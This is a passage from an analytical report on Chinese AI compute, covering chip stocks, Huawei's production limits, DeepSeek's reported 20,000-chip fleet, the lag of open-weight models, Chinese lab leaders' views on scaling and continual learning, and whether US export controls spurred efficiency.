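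A second article by ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Its author admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item. A Chinese lab can do a whole training run inside one foreign data centre, and several have done so. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the foreign data centres, but that delay matters only if a lab splits one run between distant sites. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which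 is equivalent to 37,500 H100e at about 2.5 H100e per B200.

H100-equivalents also understate China's capacity to run trained models. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by memory bandwidth, the main limit on inference, the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s.

### Chips in operation and chips free for training

Some purchased chips may still be in a warehouse or may have broken, so Epoch also estimates how much compute is running at individual sites. At Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has built a data centre full of Ascend chips, satellite images show which buildings are complete and whether the cooling-tower fans are turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the running capacity at 81,000 H100e, up from 19,000 in the summer of 2025, and projects 104,000 by the end of December 2026. The current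 capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much Chinese compute is available for training advanced models. Most of a country's chips are used for other work, such as answering users and choosing what people see on social media. The same is true in the United States, where Epoch AI found that the leading labs were not using a large part of the available compute. The seven-to-one ratio therefore compares two countries and is weak evidence about any two labs. DeepSeek reportedly has about 20,000 chips, which would be roughly 1% of China's compute and about half of what Tencent rents in Japan under one contract.

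### What limits Huawei's output?

Chinese factories can't close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that are nearly seven times as fast on average. Epoch's 2026 estimates are equivalent to 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty, the figure is only 6%.

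Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPU processors in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the compute made in China, by ChinaTalk's count.

High-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. Before the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects this stock to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to make its own.

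| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, from the stockpile and earlier smuggling |
| 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth, made in China |
| 950DT | 80,000 | High-bandwidth, smuggled |

Half of the chips don't use high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, a part of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on this memory alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

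Manufacturing technology limits the speed of each chip. US rules keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. The Shanghai company SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. The number of processors SMIC can make is less of a problem. In an older forecast, SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 silicon wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei's Ascend processors would need at most 20,000. Making more processors would be of little use without the memory they need.

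Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's chips will also get faster. If Huawei uses only Chinese memory, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and would have 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying these ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total compute in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The 2028 figures depend on two companies keeping to their plans, but even a large error would leave Huawei well behind.

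Huawei competes better on memory bandwidth. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, a buyer gets as much bandwidth per dollar as with Nvidia's $40,000 B300. Domestic chips can therefore ease the shortage sooner for inference than for training.

Imports could ease the shortage faster than any new factory. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November for Beijing's approval equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for 2026 and would increase the compute inside China by about a third over its level at the end of 2025.

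### What could DeepSeek train with 20,000 chips?

The figure for DeepSeek's fleet comes from minutes of an investor meeting, which neither the company nor Liang Wenfeng had confirmed when Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported it on 23 July 2026. According to the minutes, DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. The following calculation rests on three assumptions:

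- Each chip performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, like an H100 or H800. If the minutes meant H20s, every run would take nearly seven times as long.
- Training reaches 35% of that speed, as V3's did when operations are counted by the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. Larger clusters often do somewhat worse.
- The whole fleet works on a single run without interruption.

The fleet then performs

20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

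or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ in a month of 30 days.

According to the minutes, Liang also estimated that today's largest models have roughly 800 billion active parameters. American labs do not publish this number. For a model of that size, the table uses two token counts, 16 trillion (following Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter) and 33 trillion (the same as for DeepSeek-V4-Pro).

| Training run | Operations | Days on the whole fleet |
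|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 800 billion active parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 128 |
| 800 billion active parameters, 33 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 265 |

V3's main training took 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek could now repeat it in less than a week. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters would occupy every chip it has for four to nine months, but DeepSeek also needs chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and its users. If it could use a third of its chips for the run, training would take just over a year with 16 trillion tokens and more than two years with 33 trillion. Competitors would have released better models by then.

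According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on compute. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic above. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, the two runs would cost about $123 million and $254 million, each less than 4% of the new funding. The claim would make more sense if it covered all the research before the final run, the reinforcement learning after it and the cost of serving a model that needs 16 times as many operations per token as V4-Pro. The minutes may also be inaccurate.

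### What changed in November 2026?

The new rule on overseas data centres affects the largest and least certain part of China's supply of computing power. Tencent's contract in Japan covers 45 times the rule's threshold of about 330 B200s. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Existing suppliers have until February 2027 to obtain licences, so most of the effects reported in November were still forecasts.

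In the most specific forecast, Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, up from six months, if it loses all access to overseas compute. The forecast appears in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times that relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, Cornelißen (2026) adds that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027, but notes that all the details about the delays come from insiders. He also cites a report by The Information, an American news site, that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

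Two unnamed people told Reuters that Zhipu (Z.ai) had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of them said that the model had already been delayed because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can't have caused much of the existing delay, because it took effect only eleven days before the end of November. The Chinese technology site 快科技 also expected the model in December (*憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到*, 2026). In the meantime, Zhipu released the smaller GLM-5.4.

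*The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes Chinese reports from November that DeepSeek had limited non-paying users to save compute. Users noticed daily caps and a maximum input length, and the service cut off long conversations. The limits suggest that DeepSeek is short of chips for inference as well as training, despite V4's savings on long texts. However, growing demand could explain the limits without any new export restrictions.

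Data centres in Asia that rent out chips were approaching American companies to replace their Chinese customers, according to The Business Times. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 later fell by 7% from $7.72 an hour at the end of October. If American companies take over this capacity, the rule will also give the Chinese labs' competitors more compute.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between Chinese and American labs is much smaller in model ability than in compute. Researchers usually measure the ability gap by comparing models with downloadable weights ("open-weight" models) with the best closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

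The latest estimate is that the best Chinese open-weight model trails closed models by about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from the Progress Index, a general measure from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind even though Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, so having plenty of compute evidently doesn't guarantee a better model.

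In cybersecurity the gap is about twice as long. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills, scored where the closed models had stood six to seven months before. Other measures are spread over a similar range:

| What the measure covers | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
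| General ability, Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch's own index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks a model can complete (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking skills (Epoch) | 16 October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch) | September 2026 | about 7 months |

Epoch AI gives the general figure of four months, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives the figure on task length, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the figure on furniture.

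Part of the spread comes from which skill is being measured. A lab with little compute has to choose which skills to train. DeepSeek, for example, left images out of V3. A general index can hide a weakness in one skill.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Labs can tune their models for public questions, or train on them by accident, so the longer lag is probably closer to what users see on new problems. The same analysis finds that the lag was smallest around the release of R1.

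The lag also depends on when it is measured. Epoch made its cybersecurity estimate on 16 October, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Kimi was 64 days behind on the Progress Index that day and 93 days behind by 3 December, though the model hadn't changed. Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

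All these measures compare public models. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If American labs hold their models back for longer than Chinese labs, the true gap is wider than these measures show.

The gap in chips alone would suggest a much longer lag. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute needs

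log 7 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.1 years

to reach its rival's present level. The measured lag in ability is between three and ten months. Some of the difference comes from the counting, since the seven-to-one ratio leaves out the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad and includes American chips that no leading lab uses. Shared efficiency methods and distillation may account for much of the rest.

The November rule could lengthen the lag by slowing Moonshot's releases, even if its new models stay as close to the closed ones in quality. Assuming each Kimi model is 64 days behind at release and no other open-weight model overtakes it, the lag would grow to about eight months before the next release on a six-month schedule, and about fourteen months on a yearly one. Other Chinese labs would probably release something better in between, unless the loss of rented chips slowed them down too.

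## What do the heads of Chinese labs say about scaling?

The heads of China's leading labs want more compute, and most of them expect models to keep improving as they get larger. They disagree about how much a further increase in scale would help, and about whether the next large advance will come from scale or from a new way of learning. Two records from 2026 give their views at length: one of a public meeting in Beijing in January, and a leaked transcript of a talk that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek gave to investors in May.

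### The AGI-Next meeting

Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026. Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave talks. Tang and Lin then joined a panel with Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent. Li Guangmi, the investor who had hosted the closed meeting on DeepSeek a year earlier, chaired the panel. DeepSeek did not take part.

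ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of a 40-page Chinese transcript and only summarises Yang's talk. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* also translates the panel. The two translations differ in places, so the English wording of any remark may not be exact.

### Where the Liang transcript comes from

The record of Liang's talk is less reliable. On the night of 22 July 2026 a PDF began to circulate on the Chinese internet, and the news site Huxiu published its text the next morning. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) warns that the file came from WeChat groups and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Somebody had transcribed the talk with speech-recognition software and edited the transcript with AI, without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had not heard the recording. The file dates the meeting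 to 20 May.

The meeting almost certainly took place. A month before the leak, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors in May. 李 and 温 (2026) wrote in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, a National Business Daily account, that an institution that invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of what he had told investors. But Feng (2026) noted in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed the document.

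The details are less reliable than the general drift. The text mentions a model called "V3.2 Flash", although DeepSeek's Flash models belong to the V4 series. In the English version by The Low Down, a business newsletter, an investor asks about catching up with the "MILES/office level". This is probably a speech-recognition error for Mythos and Opus, two Anthropic models, though the translators take Miles to be DeepSeek's training software. Numbers could have been transcribed wrongly too.

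### Is more scale still worth the money?

Tang said that Zhipu would probably keep scaling. He distinguished between adding data to methods that already work and "scaling the unknown", or looking for undiscovered paradigms. On the panel he accepted that plain scaling raises the upper limit of intelligence, but called it the dumbest way to do so.

He worried about the cost of scaling. Training data had grown from 10 terabytes to 30, he said, and could perhaps grow to 100, but a lab might then spend one or two billion dollars and get very little for it. (Only Geopolitechs' translation names the currency.) He saw the same problem in reinforcement learning, which still brought gains, but smaller ones. He therefore proposed measuring "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment.

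The corrected scaling formula gives an idea of the effect. If the size of the model stays the same, going from 30 units of data to 100 lowers the loss by about 72% as much as going from 10 to 30 did. But it takes 70 more units instead of 20, so each added unit achieves only about a fifth as much. (The result is the same if Tang meant trillions of tokens, which seems likely, since Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion.)

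However, loss is not the same as intelligence, and Tang did not say how to measure intelligence. His proposal is close to the older idea of compute efficiency (算效), but it divides by everything a lab spends, not only by compute. For now, a lab can ask the question before a large training run but can't calculate the answer.

Liang is much less hesitant about scaling. In the remarks that 李 and 温 selected, he says that larger models work better and can do more, and that only a lack of compute stops DeepSeek from scaling further. DeepSeek chose the size of its models to fit the chips it had, so their size doesn't show how large a model he thinks would be enough.

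He says that when people in Silicon Valley claim scaling has reached its end, they are talking about Silicon Valley, and China is still far from that point. This is only modest reassurance, because if American labs really had reached a limit, a Chinese lab would eventually reach it too. In the question session, he makes a stronger claim: "Neither our present level of intelligence, nor America's, shows any ceiling." He may be right, but he says he has never been able to train a model of the largest size.

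Yao's answer depended on the customer. Most consumers use a chatbot as a better search engine and hardly notice when it becomes more intelligent, but businesses do. In his example, a strong model gets eight or nine of an employee's ten daily tasks right, and a weaker one gets five or six. The employee doesn't know which ones the weaker model got right, so somebody has to check them all. For business customers, Yao saw no sign that the gains from larger models and more training on real tasks were slowing.

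Lin also saw room to grow, saying in Geopolitechs' translation that reinforcement learning is at an early stage and that labs have not yet scaled it fully, partly because the world is short of the necessary infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with Tang's view that the returns from reinforcement learning were already shrinking. Both can be true if returns shrink slowly enough, but the two men would probably use additional chips differently.

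### How much of the American lead is compute?

Tang said that China's gap with the United States "might still be widening", even though recent open releases had led some people to think that China had overtaken it. He reasoned that American companies keep most of their models closed, so the success of Chinese open models proves little. Geopolitechs reports him as saying only that the gap "may not have narrowed". He cited no measurement to support either version. Later measurements put the lag of open models at between three and ten months, but they can't confirm or refute his claim, because they exclude models that the American labs have not released.

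Lin said American compute may exceed China's by one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times). Epoch AI's count of chips by country gives a ratio of about seven, so even the low end of his range looks high for the two countries as a whole. His range is more plausible for individual labs.

He was more concerned with how the chips are used. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on next-generation models, while at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute". Delivery here means the work a lab owes its customers, and Qwen has to serve the many customers of Alibaba's cloud business.

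This can make the gap in research compute much wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese lab has 10 and can spare only a tenth. The American lab then has ten times as much compute overall but 50 times as much for research. Lin gave no figures for either share, so the true ratio may be larger or smaller.

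Liang goes further than Lin. In the transcript he says compute is the cause of every difference between the two countries, including those in talent, model ability and applications. According to Huxiu's summary, compute affects talent because researchers with few chips get fewer chances to run experiments and so learn less.

Other passages don't fit such a sweeping claim, because they describe a gap that more compute would not close. When an investor asked about post-training, Liang said that the main gap was in high-quality annotated data, which people have to write or label. American companies had started earlier, while Chinese ones had worked on it seriously for only half a year. In The Low Down's translation, he says that only time, not money or chips, limits how fast DeepSeek can catch up on this. Half of the company's core researchers were labelling data.

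### What does "one-twentieth of the compute" mean?

The most quoted figure in the transcript is Liang's claim that DeepSeek achieved comparable results with about one-twentieth of America's compute. He probably meant the compute of a single leading American lab. The figure can't refer to the whole country, because twenty times DeepSeek's reported 20,000 chips is 400,000, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply that the United States had roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

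What "comparable" means also depends on the date. In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, an annotated English version, Wu (2026) points out that Liang gives several figures for the delay in quick succession: six to twelve months, twelve to eighteen months, and two years. Most news reports gave twelve to eighteen months.

The claim sounds like a twentyfold advantage in efficiency. It isn't one, because the American labs had less compute when they first reached the level that DeepSeek reached later. How much less depends on how fast their compute grows. Li Guangmi said at AGI-Next that it grows about tenfold a year at every leading model company. At that rate, a lab with a twentieth of its rival's compute, using the methods its rival used at the time, would reach the same level

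log 20 / log 10 ≈ 1.3 years

later. That is about 16 months, within the range Liang gave, so DeepSeek would have shown no advantage in efficiency at all.

A slower growth rate makes the lab look more efficient. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, the same lab should be 3.3 years behind. If it is only twelve to eighteen months behind, it must have matched its rival's earlier result with an eighth to a fifth of the compute its rival used. Part of that reduction would come from methods the whole field had learned in the meantime. Liang's figure therefore can't show how efficient DeepSeek is without an estimate of how quickly its competitors' compute was growing.

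For the future, he wanted compute equal to a larger fraction of what the Americans had, and a lag of three to six months behind them. He did not hope to close the gap with the same small share of chips.

### Money, chips and the odds of leading

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, and that this didn't include chips for research. At the speed Nvidia reached when it trained Kimi K2's design on GB300s, 50,000 of them would train a model with 800 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens in about five weeks. So Liang seems to have meant the number of chips needed to finish training quickly, rather than the minimum needed to train the model at all.

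At the $40,000 that Epoch assumes for a B300, the processors would cost about $2 billion, well within the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised. But in Wu's version, Liang says that chips are hard to get at a reasonable price, and that his procurement department would have done an awesome job if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan this year. That is about $3 billion, or two fifths of the new money. This remark suggests that supply limited DeepSeek more than funding did, although Liang also complained that Chinese companies invest less than American ones.

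Liang was optimistic about Huawei's chips but thought that production capacity might hold China back this year, next year and the year after. He thought that software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem and that Huawei's linked 950 system could replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in both performance and price. He also said that four Huawei cards equal one from Nvidia, but didn't name the models. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to the big internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

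At AGI-Next, Li Guangmi asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called even that very optimistic. This was his own estimate, and Yao had just given a different one, but a summary for investors on the site Longport presents the 20% as an industry consensus about China's chance of leading in a new paradigm.

Yao thought the probability "quite high". He argued that once somebody has shown something can be done, Chinese teams copy it quickly and often improve on it, as they had done with electric cars. But he said China would have to solve its compute problem, above all by making its own lithography machines, and develop a better market for business software. (In Epoch's analysis, memory limits Huawei's output more than lithography does, so better machines alone might not be enough.) He thought the most important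 condition was having enough people willing to take risks on unproven ideas, and said Chinese researchers prefer safe problems. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, Yao named OpenAI.

He was confident that China could win a race along a known route, but much less sure that it would find the next route.

### Continual learning

All of these men expect the next route to involve models that keep learning after they are trained. A trained language model can use what a person puts in the prompt, but it doesn't get better at a job by doing it for two months, as a new employee would. Learning in this way is called continual learning, or autonomous learning.

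Liang puts continual learning first. He describes progress towards AGI as a staircase, with long reasoning as last year's step, agents as this year's and continual learning as the next. After that, he expects models to develop their own successors, at first gradually and together with people, and only then to move into robots. In his view, a model without continual learning would not deserve to be called the next generation. He chose this order because a model that learns would speed up DeepSeek's own research and general intelligence would then be easy to build, whereas building it by hand with ever more labelled data is slow and exhausting.

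He also admits that nobody in the world has found a method that works. DeepSeek had many promising ideas and no success yet.

Tang was sure that a new paradigm would arrive in 2026, through continual learning, memory or models that combine several senses, and hoped Zhipu would find it. Yao thought the change had already begun, without any single breakthrough. He cited Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, which he said retrained its models on users' data every few hours. Lin, the least excited of the three, said that existing memory systems mostly recalled past events and that it would take at least another year before a model with memory felt like an old friend.

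### Does such research need many chips?

An investor asked Liang how he would divide resources between continual learning, which may not work, and catching up with existing models, which probably will. He answered that there was nothing to divide. On the chips required for this kind of exploration, he said "it needs very few, and what it needs is ideas." He compared it to a lucky dip, in which anybody can reach into the bag. The Chinese text in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) has the same remark but begins it with "CoT" (chain of thought), so he may have been recalling how DeepSeek worked on long reasoning.

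If he is right, the chip shortage matters much less for the next paradigm than for the present one. Some evidence supports him. Lin told the summit that Qwen had tested its early ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it could not run every experiment on one with 7 billion. Yao, too, thought China lacked risk-takers more than it lacked chips for this kind of work.

But an idea still has to be tested, and tests on small models can mislead. In DeepSeek's early trials for R1, reinforcement learning did little for small models, so a team with only a handful of chips might have dropped the method as a failure. Continual learning could turn out the same way, or it could work in small models from the start, and nobody can know which before finding a method.

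Liang's remark also fits poorly with his explanation of the talent gap. If researchers learn less because they run fewer experiments, then chips matter for exploratory research after all. And Lin, whose team had to give most of its compute to customers, said that a major difference between the two countries is the compute American labs put into next-generation research. The two positions are closer if Liang meant only the first stage, when people are still thinking and trying things out on a small scale, because Lin was describing everything after that stage.

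### Efficiency as a way to afford more scale

Chinese labs are known for efficiency, and all these men value it. None of them offers it as a reason to stop buying chips.

Liang is the most explicit. He says low cost is part of DeepSeek's vision because ordinary people should be able to pay for its models, and also because lower costs let DeepSeek train larger ones. With a fixed amount of compute, better efficiency lets a lab train a bigger model, whereas a large company can add resources instead. Elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 remarks that the publication says it gathered from several sources, contains the same argument in nearly the same words, so the argument probably isn't a transcription error. DeepSeek's own report on V4.1-Flash also describes an efficient model as a starting point for further scaling.

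Yang made a similar argument at AGI-Next. He wanted to improve models through token efficiency and longer context, and he expected the combination to produce better agents. Longport describes higher token efficiency as the key to breaking through the ceiling on intelligence when compute is limited. But Moonshot used Muon, its main method for improving token efficiency, to train a model with a trillion parameters, which suggests that it doesn't see efficiency as an alternative to size.

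Lin said that poverty forces labs to be efficient. He sometimes felt that rich labs wasted chips on models that turned out to be useless, while poor ones had to adapt their algorithms and hardware systems to each other. He hoped this pressure might lead to something new, such as a model and a chip designed together. Alibaba had missed one chance to do this. In 2021 its chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers three years later, because a new chip takes that long to develop. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Three years later he was still there and models were still Transformers, and he regretted not pushing harder for a joint design.

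Tang comes closest to treating efficiency as a substitute for scaling. He said that getting the same gain in intelligence from less input would be the critical breakthrough, especially now that returns were falling. But he planned to add more data, and he wanted new methods partly because retraining a large model for every improvement is too expensive. A method that produced more intelligence per unit of investment would normally be a reason to invest more.

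### What the speakers had to gain

Several speakers had an interest in saying that China needs more compute. Li Guangmi, a venture capitalist, closed the panel by calling for more capital and chips for Chinese AGI research. Tang had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong, and according to ChinaTalk the company focuses on state customers. He wanted the government to improve conditions for risky research, and a widening gap with the United States is a good argument for help. Admitting that gap is also awkward for the founder of a newly listed company, which makes his claim somewhat more believable.

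Liang was speaking to people about to invest in his company. Investors like to hear that the only thing missing is a resource money can buy, and that the team has done well with very little of it. The claim that compute explains every gap and the figure of one-twentieth would therefore both help him raise money. His remarks that would not help are stronger evidence of what he thinks. He told investors that DeepSeek was far from turning fully to business, that it could not afford to train the largest models, and that nobody knew how to achieve what he considered the most important next step. He also put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the round, two fifths of the total.

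Liang's relations with the state are harder to judge. He said that "the government won't give me a single cent", but Zhang reported that a state vehicle, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, was among the investors. ChinaTalk thinks he meant to assure investors that DeepSeek would manage its finances soundly. Liang also spoke of a "historic mission" when he described how China would escape its dependence on foreign hardware. He may have been speaking from conviction, or using the language people expect from a national champion. His praise of Huawei's chips is ambiguous in the same way, since ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek bought them mainly to support Chinese hardware.

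These labs say they want more scale, and they have scaled up when they could. A month after Tang warned about falling returns, Zhipu released GLM-5, which had a much larger training run than DeepSeek-V3. The run for DeepSeek's V4-Pro was larger still.

The US rule on overseas data centres came six months after Liang's talk and ten months after AGI-Next, so neither Liang nor the AGI-Next speakers took it into account. The closest thing to a reaction from one of these labs is a reported forecast by Moonshot, Yang's lab, that losing its overseas compute would at least double the time between its major releases. Moonshot made this forecast even though it had published some of the world's best methods for saving compute.

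## Did the export controls cause the efficiency?

Many commentators say that the chip shortage made Chinese labs efficient. This means that the same labs would have been less efficient if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. Nobody can observe that alternative directly, and the fact that efficient models followed a shortage isn't enough to establish the claim.

Some go further and say that the controls backfired, leaving Chinese AI better off. For that to be true, the controls must have led to efficiency gains that labs would not have found anyway, and those gains must outweigh the loss of chips. If the controls cut a lab's chips to a third, they would have to triple its efficiency just to leave its effective compute where it would have been.

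### The argument from scarcity

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings nine days after R1's release, argues that the controls encouraged efficiency. It says that engineers with almost unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them well, while engineers in China look for better methods because they know they can't take the lead by adding more chips. It concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI.

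Others agreed, with varying confidence. The World Economic Forum (2025) credited the controls with prompting a burst of improvisation across China's AI sector. In *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called DeepSeek's efficiency "likely a knock-on effect" of the controls. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, made a similar argument about attention mechanisms in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He said Chinese labs had found more efficient algorithms because they had less compute, while American labs at first put more compute into an inefficient technique.

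The mechanism is plausible, and Lin Junyang of Alibaba has described it as an insider. But most of these authors infer the cause from the timing. Burke's comparison is also hard to check, because the leading American labs don't publish the attention designs of their best models.

V3's engineering is better evidence because DeepSeek designed part of it to cope with the H800's weakened links, so each step from the export rule to the engineering method can be traced. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites industry analyst Ben Thompson's observation that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with limited bandwidth.

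However, these methods mostly compensate for the limits the export controls imposed, so a lab with H100s needs them less. DeepSeek's largest saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which helps on any chip and adds traffic to the slow links. The evidence that the controls caused a method is therefore strongest for the methods that gave DeepSeek the least advantage over a lab with better chips.

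The controls could still have contributed to the larger savings, since a lab with few chips has more to gain from any method that uses fewer of them. Most of the dispute is about this indirect effect.

### Does a shortage help or hinder research?

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, argues that scarcity also makes discovery harder. They compare training a model to a chemical experiment, in which researchers try many mixtures and throw most away. A lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. They add that if less compute produced better innovation, startups with little compute would lead the field, but the leaders are companies that have spent over $500 million on chips.

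Their point about startups shows that scarcity doesn't produce the best models, but it could still produce efficient ones, because a startup could get more out of each chip than Google does and still be far behind. Their point about experiments is harder to answer, because finding efficient methods also takes compute, as it did in DeepSeek's trial of 8-bit training and Moonshot's tests for Kimi K2.

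A shortage therefore makes each saving in compute more valuable but reduces the number of ideas a lab can test. Which effect is larger probably depends on how severe the shortage is. The participants in the January 2025 meeting thought that 1,000 chips could be enough to explore a new idea and that 100 were too few. DeepSeek always had far more than 100.

The timing also raises doubts. Sam Winter-Levy, the other participant in the Carnegie discussion, pointed out that DeepSeek bought most of its training chips while the sales were legal, and that the controls only began to have a real effect in October 2023. CSIS explains the delay. US officials had expected Nvidia to need years to design a chip that met the 2022 limits. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that let it switch off faulty parts, and it blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links. The resulting A800, and the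 H800 after it, were so close to the originals that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, though not all of that was for AI chips.

DeepSeek published its latent attention method in May 2024, about seven months after the rules that stopped sales of the H800. It probably did some of the work while Chinese companies could still legally buy fast chips. This weakens the case that the controls caused the efficiency but doesn't refute it, because companies also prepare for shortages they expect, and the first rules had given them good reason to expect one.

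### Code and papers after the controls

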